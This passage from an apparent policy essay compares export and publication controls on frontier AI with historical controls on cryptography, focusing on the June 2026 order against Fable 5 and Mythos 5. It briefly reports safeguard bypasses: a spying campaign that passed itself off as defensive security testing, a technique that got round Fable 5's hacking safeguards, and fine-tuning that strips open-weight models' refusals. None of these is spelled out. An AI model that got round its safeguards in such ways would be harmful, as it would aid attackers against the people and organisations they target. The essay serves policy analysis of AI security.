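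Hosting is the other large difference. Nobody could have withdrawn PGP once people had copied it, but a developer can switch off a model it hosts. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of its models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company switched them off for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones. A developer can therefore offer a hosted model widely and still respond if the danger proves greater than expected.

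But a developer can stop misuse only after noticing it. In 2025 a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, disguising the work as defensive security testing. Anthropic detected the campaign after a few of the intrusions had succeeded.

AI training methods most resemble 1970s cryptography research, because reviewers struggle to tell which results are dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that high-risk organisations submit their results to an authority before publishing them, and cites the Invention Secrecy Act as a precedent. It also acknowledges that researchers lack a strong basis for predicting how a change in training will affect what a model can do. NSA reviewers had the same trouble with the grant proposal that led to RSA. Unlike RSA, though, a new training method is of little use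 without chips.

### How long a secret lasts

A secret can be worth keeping even if others will eventually find it. Suppose that n other groups are looking for a result, that each finds it at a constant rate of r a year, and that the groups work independently. The probability that the secret survives for t years is then

e^(−nrt)

In this example with invented numbers, a group working alone discovers the secret at a rate of 0.2 a year, which means it takes five years on average. With five such groups, the probability that the secret remains undiscovered is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, after half a year and 0.14 after two years. With 20 groups, the probability falls to 0.14 after half a year.

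Secrecy helps when defenders can finish their repairs before anyone else finds the flaw. If five groups are searching for it, a software company that needs a month to fix the flaw has a 92 per cent chance of finishing in time, while an operator that needs five years to replace its old radios has less than a 1 per cent chance.

Real repairs take an unpredictable time, and outsiders can get a result without rediscovering it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, allows for both. Attackers obtain a substitute for the withheld model at a rate λ, which adds together every route open to them, including theft, leaks, foreign releases and training their own model on a hosted model's answers. Chosen defenders receive the model early and put protections in place at a rate μ, and the developer releases it to everyone after τ years. The probability that the defenders finish before attackers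 get either the substitute or the public release is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers take three months (λ = 4). A one-year head start then succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and so would an unlimited one. A longer delay would therefore make very little difference in this case, and the developer would do better to help defenders work faster or to protect the weights from theft.

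Both formulas treat the loss of a secret as a single event. In practice, the consequences depend on who discovers the secret. An honest researcher may report a software flaw to the manufacturer, while an intelligence agency may keep it for its own use.

### When discoveries come together

The assumption of independence is doubtful because researchers read the same papers and use the same tools. Dropping it can lengthen or shorten the estimate of how long a secret will last. The table gives the probability that a secret survives under three sets of assumptions.

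| Assumption | Half a year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent groups, each at 0.2 a year | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| The problem is equally likely to be easy (0.4 a year for each group) or beyond all five | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Five independent groups, plus a new shared tool that arrives at a rate of 1 a year and solves the problem for everyone | 0.37 | 0.002 |

Each group has the same average rate in the first two rows. But if the groups face the same difficulty, a year without a rediscovery is good evidence that the problem is hard, and the secret will probably last much longer. This may partly explain why IBM's knowledge of differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years. A shared tool shortens the delay and gives all the groups the result at once, so defenders get no warning from an isolated first rediscovery.

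Software vulnerabilities provide the best data on rediscovery. According to the security company Flashpoint, RAND, an American research institute, estimated in 2017 that outsiders find about 5.7 per cent of secret flaws each year and that a flaw stays out of public view for 6.9 years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more rediscovery, with a second person finding 12.7 per cent of the flaws in their data. The rate ranged from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system.

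More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries of flaws in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. A constant rate of rediscovery would have spread them much more evenly, so people were probably looking in the same places at the same time. Repairs could also explain some of this pattern, because nobody can rediscover a flaw after the manufacturer has fixed it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out that slower repairs give other people more time to find the same flaw.

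AI models are now a shared tool of the kind in the table's last row. Bagnall (2026) quotes Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a software security mailing list. Lang had seen several independent groups use AI to find the same flaw while developers were still keeping it secret. Another participant thought developers should treat any flaw that AI finds as already public.

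That advice may be too pessimistic about attackers. CyberScoop reports that the security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers are known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for other flaws. Even if many people can find a flaw, perhaps none of them will use it for harm, though some attacks go unnoticed and others may come later.

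### Information hazards

The rate of rediscovery also rises when outsiders learn that there is something to find. The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, includes this among the ways in which true information can do damage. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. He first classifies these hazards by how the information travels:

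- **Data:** Specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
- **Idea:** A general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the details. Just showing that something is possible can encourage others to try.
- **Attention:** The information is already public, but someone points out which part of it is most useful for harm.
- **Template:** People copy a harmful example, such as a bad role model.
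- **Signalling:** An action reveals something about the person who takes it. Serious researchers may avoid an important subject because it attracts cranks.
- **Evocation:** A vivid description provokes a harmful state of mind that a dry one would not.

Bostrom also sorts information hazards by their effects. The NSA was mostly worried about what he calls an enemy hazard, in which information makes an opponent stronger.

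Each of these hazards calls for a different restriction. Model weights are data, so a developer can publish a general account of a model while keeping the weights secret. Secrecy about the weights doesn't address an idea hazard, because rivals learn from the announcement that the model's abilities are achievable. In cryptography, an impractical wartime telephone scheme was enough to convince James Ellis that public-key encryption was possible.

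Trying to suppress information can draw attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. The NSA's secrecy order on the Seattle voice scrambler likewise publicized that device. An adversary who sees someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth pursuing.

Bostrom also considers not making the discovery at all. If a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret from its enemy, inventing new ones faster may not lengthen its lead and may only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. An AI company that withholds its best model while racing to build the next one could have the same problem if rivals keep catching up. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which open-weight models trailed the best closed ones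 by only 6 to 12 months.

Bostrom catalogues harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, so his classification can't settle whether to publish. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) involved such a decision. The study found that AI models helped people with little training in biology match or beat experts on computer-based tasks. The researchers recognised that this finding was an attention hazard, but published it without the practical details because people working on biological security needed the warning.

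Caution about publishing also makes the danger harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who test whether AI helps people make weapons may break security laws or treaties, so they often test whether it helps with harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the data about governments' use of AI is classified. Officials may therefore have to decide on restrictions with poor evidence of the danger.

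### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the manufacturer time to fix them. In February 2019 OpenAI borrowed this idea when it delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing text. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students soon made their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile.

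Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, question whether the comparison is sound. They argue that publication gives little help to attackers who would have discovered the result themselves or got it from one another, or to those who could not use it. It most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it.

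Who benefits from a publication depends on what the researcher publishes. A new insight helps strong experts who had nearly found it themselves. Working code helps weaker programmers, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A developer can therefore publish a paper and withhold the weights without being inconsistent.

Publication helps defenders if they did not already know about the problem and can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people would work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how easily it could reach everyone who needs it. For software flaws, the answers tend to favour publication. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers could often have found the flaw on their own, so publishing it helps them less.

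Publishing knowledge helps defenders less in some other fields. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and one of its locks. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. To fix the weakness, owners all over the world would have had to replace their locks by hand. Nuclear engineering is an even clearer case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better shelter.

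Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often closer to these cases than to software flaws, because it exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to give up. Software that detects fake voices might require someone to monitor calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

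Their contrast between AI and software is less convincing now than it was in 2020, because AI models have become good at finding software flaws. Defenders can patch those flaws, so the usual case for disclosure applies if they can patch them quickly enough. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. The contrast still holds for biological misuse and for released model weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can ensure every copy of a published model receives a safety update.

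Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defense and tell researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is sensible advice for a professional society or a government, which can change what many people do, but it is open to dispute for a single laboratory. A laboratory that withholds a result while its rivals publish may achieve very little, just as the NSA would have achieved little if only a few authors had sent it their papers.

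### Whom a restriction delays

Commey's 2026 model partly replies to Shevlane and Dafoe by quantifying their question of who would get the knowledge anyway. If well-resourced attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders, a restriction gives the attackers a head start. For example, an intelligence agency may steal the weights or use a foreign model while a hospital waits for permission. If defenders find substitutes faster, release helps attackers more than defenders. In one example, attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After a year, release has added 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders.

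Casual attackers gain almost the full benefit of a release because they rarely have any substitute for the released information. Export controls on encryption worked best against ordinary users, which was a poor result because most of them were harmless. The same result could be good for dangerous biological information, if the main fear is an amateur who could not cause harm without it.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, giving chosen defenders a head start before release in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent, and release with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Permanent control came out best in 8 per cent of combinations with a narrow range and 32 per cent with a wide one. The amount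 of casual misuse affected whether permanent control came out best more than the speed of sophisticated attackers did.

The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. If a foreign company releases a similar AI model, both may get it on the same day, and the restriction no longer holds back either. The model can't estimate how bad a catastrophe would be, so Commey has to supply that figure as an input. For a pandemic, it could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

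*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI systems able to do research could spread dangerous knowledge irreversibly, and that openness may not favour defenders against biological risks. This strengthens the case for withholding some results. But the same systems would help outsiders rediscover what a laboratory withheld, so more of the protection would have to come from controls on laboratories, materials and access to the AI systems.

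## Restricting AI models and the knowledge of how to build them

The United States has put AI models under export control twice. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the next administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. A June 2026 order stopped foreigners from using two models that Anthropic hosted, and lasted 18 days. Neither measure restricted research into how to build models, though some people have proposed doing so.

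### The 2025 rule on model weights

President Biden's Commerce Department announced the first rule a week before he left office. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), exporters would have needed permission to send abroad the weights of any closed model that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies would have been largely exempt if they stored the weights securely. Officials would normally have refused applications to supply anyone else, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The threshold was about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the rule covered no model already on the market.

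Like the key-length limits of the 1990s, the threshold was a number that officials used because they could not measure danger directly. But the 2025 rule made more allowance for foreign availability. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so American companies would have been free to export more powerful closed models whenever a company anywhere released a stronger open one. The 40-bit limit on encryption had no such adjustment, and it stayed in force for years while foreign companies sold DES.

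A count of operations also goes out of date. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better training methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that estimate, a developer who wanted to match a 10²⁶-operation model t months later would need this many operations:

10²⁶ × 2^(−t/8)

After two years, training a new model of the same ability would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the threshold, so the rule would no longer have covered it. Officials would have had to keep lowering the threshold to control models of that ability.

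Showing controlled weights to a foreigner inside the United States would normally count as a deemed export, but the rule exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau promised a replacement, but Woodward and Rogoyski knew of none in August 2026. Because nobody had to obey the rule, it provides no evidence about whether controls on weights work.

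### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. The government then learned that researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking.

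On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. This type of letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Harvard Law Review points out that one of the rules he cited concerns military intelligence in a group of countries that includes Russia and China. But his order also covered citizens of allied countries. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

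Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was switching off both models for every customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Export rules had also changed what Americans could use in the 1990s, when software companies found it too expensive to sell strong encryption at home and a weak version abroad, but this time Americans lost the product altogether. Anthropic could perhaps have built a nationality check with a few months' notice, so the order's speed caused much of the damage at home.

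Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26 in a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the controls on Fable 5. On June 30 he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new filter to block the reported technique and promised government testers more early access to future models.

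### Foreign staff and recruitment

For two weeks, Anthropic could not let its foreign employees use its best models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that a control like this might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Rozenshtein also thought it would make foreign experts much harder to hire in the long run.

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals excludes most of the laboratories' engineers. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the order did not cover immigrants who had become citizens or permanent residents, so the share of staff it affected was probably much lower.

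Recruitment from abroad had collapsed before the order. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing Stanford University's AI Index, report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with a fall of 80 per cent in 2025 alone. These figures imply that arrivals in 2024 were about 55 per cent of the 2017 level, so about half of the fall came in 2025, when no company had to obey an export rule on models. Woodward and Rogoyski think immigration restrictions have reduced American companies' access to experts. The effect of an 18-day order would be hard to detect against such a large fall in arrivals.

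The order also created work for Anthropic's customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, guidance from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, told companies to find out which foreign employees and contractors could access the models, either directly or through internal tools. A cautious employer might keep foreigners away from such tools entirely. OpenBSD similarly kept Americans out of its cryptographic work in the 1990s so that American rules would not apply. Exempting employees, as officials did in the 2025 rule and again on June 26, removes much of this problem.

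### Approved customers

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 companies, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, had access to Mythos at the start of June through Anthropic's programme for defenders. Anthropic had invited the companies itself, but after June 26 the government decided who could regain access. On June 26, OpenAI announced that it would at first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. It did this at the administration's request but said publicly that such reviews were not sustainable.

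Munitions licences for encryption also named each customer, and the government made exceptions for banks. But a bank knew that moving money was the kind of use officials would accept. Woodward and Rogoyski object that the government published no criteria for the June restrictions, so an organisation missing from the annex could not tell what it would have to change.

The 1992 export deal is perhaps a closer comparison, because it gave one company's ciphers a quick route to approval that its rivals lacked. An organisation with Mythos 5 can search its own products for flaws with a tool that a smaller competitor can't buy. This advantage remains even though the licence requirement ended after 18 days, because Anthropic still limits Mythos 5 to selected partners and consults the government about adding more. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to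 let the government approve customers for their most advanced models.

This kind of access concentrates expertise as well as sales. Amazon, whose researchers found the problem with Fable 5's safeguards, is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are now helping Anthropic write a standard for judging how serious such problems are. These companies are sensible choices because they know the models well, but outsiders will have to trust much of their judgment, as they once had to trust IBM and the NSA about DES. Anthropic has invited independent researchers to report weaknesses in Fable 5, which helps, but few of them can examine Mythos 5.

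### What defenders lost

Programmers use models like these to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Axios reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose work stopped mid-task. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who called the order an "own goal" for national defence. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the order did not improve safety at all.

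No one has counted the flaws that went unrepaired in those two weeks. The loss was smaller than a ban on all AI tools would have caused, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available. Anthropic says several of these models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found, as described in the report that alarmed the government. Defenders could therefore continue routine work, but they lost access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

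The new filter has a longer-lasting drawback. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set its filters to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin for error, and the government's intervention led it to widen that margin. Fable 5 is now slightly less useful to every user, American or foreign. Americans who downloaded Netscape's export browser were in a similar position, though a refused request is much less dangerous than a 40-bit key. Fable 5 users also get a notice when the filter blocks a request, and a weaker model answers instead, whereas few people with a 40-bit browser knew that they were exposed.

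### The search for other suppliers

William Reinsch once ran the Commerce Department's export controls. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that strict American controls on encryption and other technologies encouraged customers to buy elsewhere and other countries to develop substitutes. He expects the same with AI, but he also thinks uncontrolled access to it is dangerous.

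Competitors saw an opportunity in the order. The day after it was issued, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised that anyone could use it across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three announcements as responses to the order. They may be right about the advertising, but the order can't have led Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, because training a leading model takes much longer than a day.

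They also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from less than 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. Most of this growth must have come before June. Low prices probably explain more of it than fear of export controls does.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to react more slowly and spend more. They compare AI to satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made its civilian GPS signal less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. The French president has already warned that European governments can't build on AI models that might disappear overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order was not a deliberate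 attack on Europe or any other ally. That seems right, but a government that lost access has almost as much reason to look for another supplier even if it wasn't the target.

A country will find it harder to build its own leading AI model than buyers found it to get stronger encryption. Brokat, which sold stronger encryption to German banks, won half the European market within about four years of opening. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run for a leading model to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and they conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to building such models independently. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

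Most countries that want an alternative will therefore have to run open-weight models, and the best of these are Chinese. These countries will also need expensive equipment. Moonshot, another Chinese company, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its Kimi K3 model. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store copies of the weights on their own computers and buy enough chips to run the models, because a foreign hosting service can close as suddenly as Fable 5 did.

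The foreign supply of AI models is also more concentrated than the foreign supply of encryption was. By 1999 researchers had found encryption products from 35 foreign countries, and no single government could have withdrawn them all. The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from releasing their next models, which might leave other countries with older ones. If the US and Chinese governments wanted an agreement to restrict AI, it would be far more effective than the 33-country Wassenaar Arrangement was at restricting encryption.

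### How far behind open-weight models are

The delay that a control on closed American models can achieve depends on how far open-weight models trail them. Researchers usually estimate this lag by finding when closed models first matched an open model's test results.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made such estimates for cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The research group Epoch AI collects its own in *Open-weight models* and also publishes an index of general ability.

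| Source | Period | Ability measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Open models seem to lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, and some tests probably understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of test questions and finds that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private questions but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers may have trained their models on some of the public questions, deliberately or not.

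Models only a few months apart can also differ greatly in what they can do. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 within a week of its announcement, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws exploited to gain full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
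| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

A human expert would need about 20 hours for the network attack. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the comparison shows. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

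In July, then, an attacker who could use only open-weight models was at a disadvantage, and a government had something to gain by keeping the best closed models from that attacker. But a model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous. Kimi K3 had also completed an attack that only closed models had managed before, and Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM 5.3, a newer version of the Chinese model released during the June dispute, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

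### Whether the June order could have worked

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the United States cannot keep its lead by denying AI to others. Their main evidence is that Chinese models caught up during three years of increasingly strict chip controls. They suspect the controls helped China catch up by forcing its companies to find cheaper methods. As with encryption, nobody knows what would have happened without the controls, and the gap might have closed faster.

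Woodward and Rogoyski see some merit in the argument that restrictions are futile, but they reply that a restriction that eventually fails still "fails slowly". A country could suffer real harm during several months without the best models. Although they describe the encryption controls as a failure, their reply is close to Diffie and Landau's view that the controls succeeded for decades before failing.

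Restrictions on AI models seem to cause shorter delays than restrictions on encryption did. Most foreigners waited years for a browser with strong encryption, while estimates for 2026 suggest that people who can't use the best American models wait four to seven months for something similar. Several months can be enough to repair many software flaws, but only if defenders have the better model during that time. The June 12 order took the model away from defenders too. The June 26 letter made more sense because it gave Mythos 5 back to defenders first.

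Some people did believe the danger was grave. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor flaws. It later tested eight other models and found that all of them, including Kimi K2.7, an older open-weight model from China, could produce the most serious result in the report.

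If Anthropic's tests are right, foreigners could already get what the government was trying to keep from them. In the 1990s the Commerce Department had to consider such evidence, but Lutnick's letter gave no sign that he had. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the government has not published contrary evidence, and anyone with access to the other models and the report could repeat the tests.

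Restricting access by nationality would have been a poor response even to a grave danger. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost it. A control based on what users do, or on how well an organisation protects its access, would address the danger better. Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want Congress to pass a law with clear standards for blocking unsafe models. Such a law would at least make officials explain these choices.

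### Companies' unpublished methods

Export controls on models do not stop anyone from learning how to build one. AI companies used to publish most of their methods, but the leading ones now keep many secret. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety.

This kind of secrecy has a better record than the NSA's attempts to restrain academics. GCHQ and IBM withheld their own employees' discoveries and kept their known leads in cryptography for between three months and about 16 years. Leads in AI seem to be at the short end of that range. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, but kept the details secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released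 R1, which worked in a similar way, along with a paper explaining how to train it.

DeepSeek may have had help, since OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. But o1 had also shown everyone that the approach worked. A company can keep its methods secret when it sells a model, but the sale still reveals that such methods exist. GCHQ had no product to sell, so it could keep secret even the fact that public-key cryptography was possible.

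Some people want AI companies to be more secretive, like GCHQ. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that protecting "algorithmic secrets", the key ideas behind better training, was even more urgent than protecting model weights. He thought companies were already developing ideas that much more powerful models would depend on. His proposals included strict staff vetting and limits on what each employee could know.

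These measures would probably lengthen the leads, but they would also slow the companies down. Restricting work to people with clearances probably slowed GCHQ down too. Strict vetting could slow American AI companies more than it slowed GCHQ if it excluded many of their foreign employees.

Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Woodward and Rogoyski think the history of encryption shows that controls weaken as experts move to the countries with the best rewards and equipment, but the cryptography record gives this little support. The programmers behind SSLeay and OpenBSD already lived abroad, and American cryptographers did not follow them in large numbers. Movement may matter more in AI, because running a large training project takes practical experience that is hard to get from papers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that money alone does not buy the leading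 laboratories' know-how. If so, losing a few experienced people is a greater risk to a company than a published paper.

### Proposals to restrict research

A government could also try to stop the research. The draft treaty of November 2025 on preventing the premature creation of superintelligence would restrict research as well as training, and cites American secrecy orders as a precedent. The treaty relies on monitoring chips, which gets harder as better methods let developers train a dangerous model with fewer chips. Restricting research into more efficient training would keep the limits on chips useful for longer.

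Secrecy orders are a weak precedent for a treaty to keep AI research secret. The peacetime orders of the 1970s could not stop researchers who published their work without seeking a patent, and AI researchers often post their papers online before peer review. The wartime orders kept thousands of inventions secret, but nearly all of them for five years at most, and among people who wanted to win the same war. A treaty would need researchers in rival countries to stay silent for much longer, and many of them do not believe in the danger.

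The size of the field is another obstacle. In the early 1980s the NSA could have read every new cryptography paper, since there were fewer than 100 a year. NeurIPS, one of several large AI conferences, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. If one reviewer could examine 100 papers a year with reasonable care, NeurIPS alone would require more than 200 reviewers.

A narrower system might be manageable. Developers usually have to test new methods for the most powerful models on thousands of chips, which only a few organisations have. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests reviewing only the results of high-risk organisations, which could reduce the work to something like the NSA's in 1982. But the treaty most needs to stop research that makes training cheaper, and a university or small company can do some of that research because it needs fewer chips.

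Competent reviewers would be hard to find too. The NSA employed many of the world's best cryptographers, and they still approved the proposal that led to RSA. Many of the people best able to judge a new training method work for the company that invented it or for a competitor that would benefit from reading about it. AISI and CAISI have their own experts, but much of their published work tests finished models, which is easier than predicting from a paper what a future model will be able to do.

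Officials can be uncertain even about a finished model. CEPA reports that the American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Three days after the release, the American government decided that foreigners could not use it, and 18 days later it reversed that decision. An author whose paper went through a similar process might wait weeks for a decision that officials then change.

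Compulsory review would also affect who stayed in the field. During the Second World War, secrecy orders drove many small firms out of patenting, while firms with government contracts continued to patent. University researchers without an approved partner would be in a similar position to the small firms. Some would probably move to topics they could still publish on, leaving the largest companies with an even larger share of the people who understand how powerful models work. Governments would then have fewer independent experts to hire as reviewers.

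If the United States alone imposed such rules, Chinese laboratories could go on publishing their methods, as DeepSeek did with R1. The draft is meant to prevent this by binding many countries. The NSA had an easier task in the 1970s, because a few American universities produced most of the open research it worried about, but it still could not stop publication.

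## Restricting dangerous information that AI models provide

The NSA's reviewers in the 1980s had to guess which research papers might prove dangerous. An AI company that wants to stop its model from helping someone build a weapon has an easier task, because it can list the dangerous subjects in advance. It can then remove material on those subjects from the training data, block answers about them, or give those answers only to users it has vetted.

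### Removing material from the training data

A language model learns facts from its training text, so its developer can try to keep dangerous facts out by removing some of that text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material that could help with biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, then a small classifier to select which of those to drop. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training.

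The filtered models had little knowledge of the dangerous subject and performed about as well as the others on everything else. People can usually undo an open-weight model's refusals with a little more training, but these models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about biological threats. That was more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

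Filtering leaves a large gap, though, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example by connecting it to a search engine. Filtering is therefore a bigger obstacle for a novice who doesn't know what to look for than for an expert who has the relevant papers. The filtered models were also small by current standards, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing facts from related ones.

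A filtered model lacks the same knowledge whether a vaccine researcher or a terrorist downloads it, and the developer can't restore that knowledge by checking the researcher's credentials. The researcher has to supply the missing papers or find another model. But filtering is the only one of these restrictions that keeps working after a developer releases the weights.

### Refusals and filters

Developers of hosted models train them to refuse dangerous requests. Users keep finding ways to trick the models into answering, so some developers add separate classifiers that monitor the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples that it generated from a written list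 of allowed and forbidden content.

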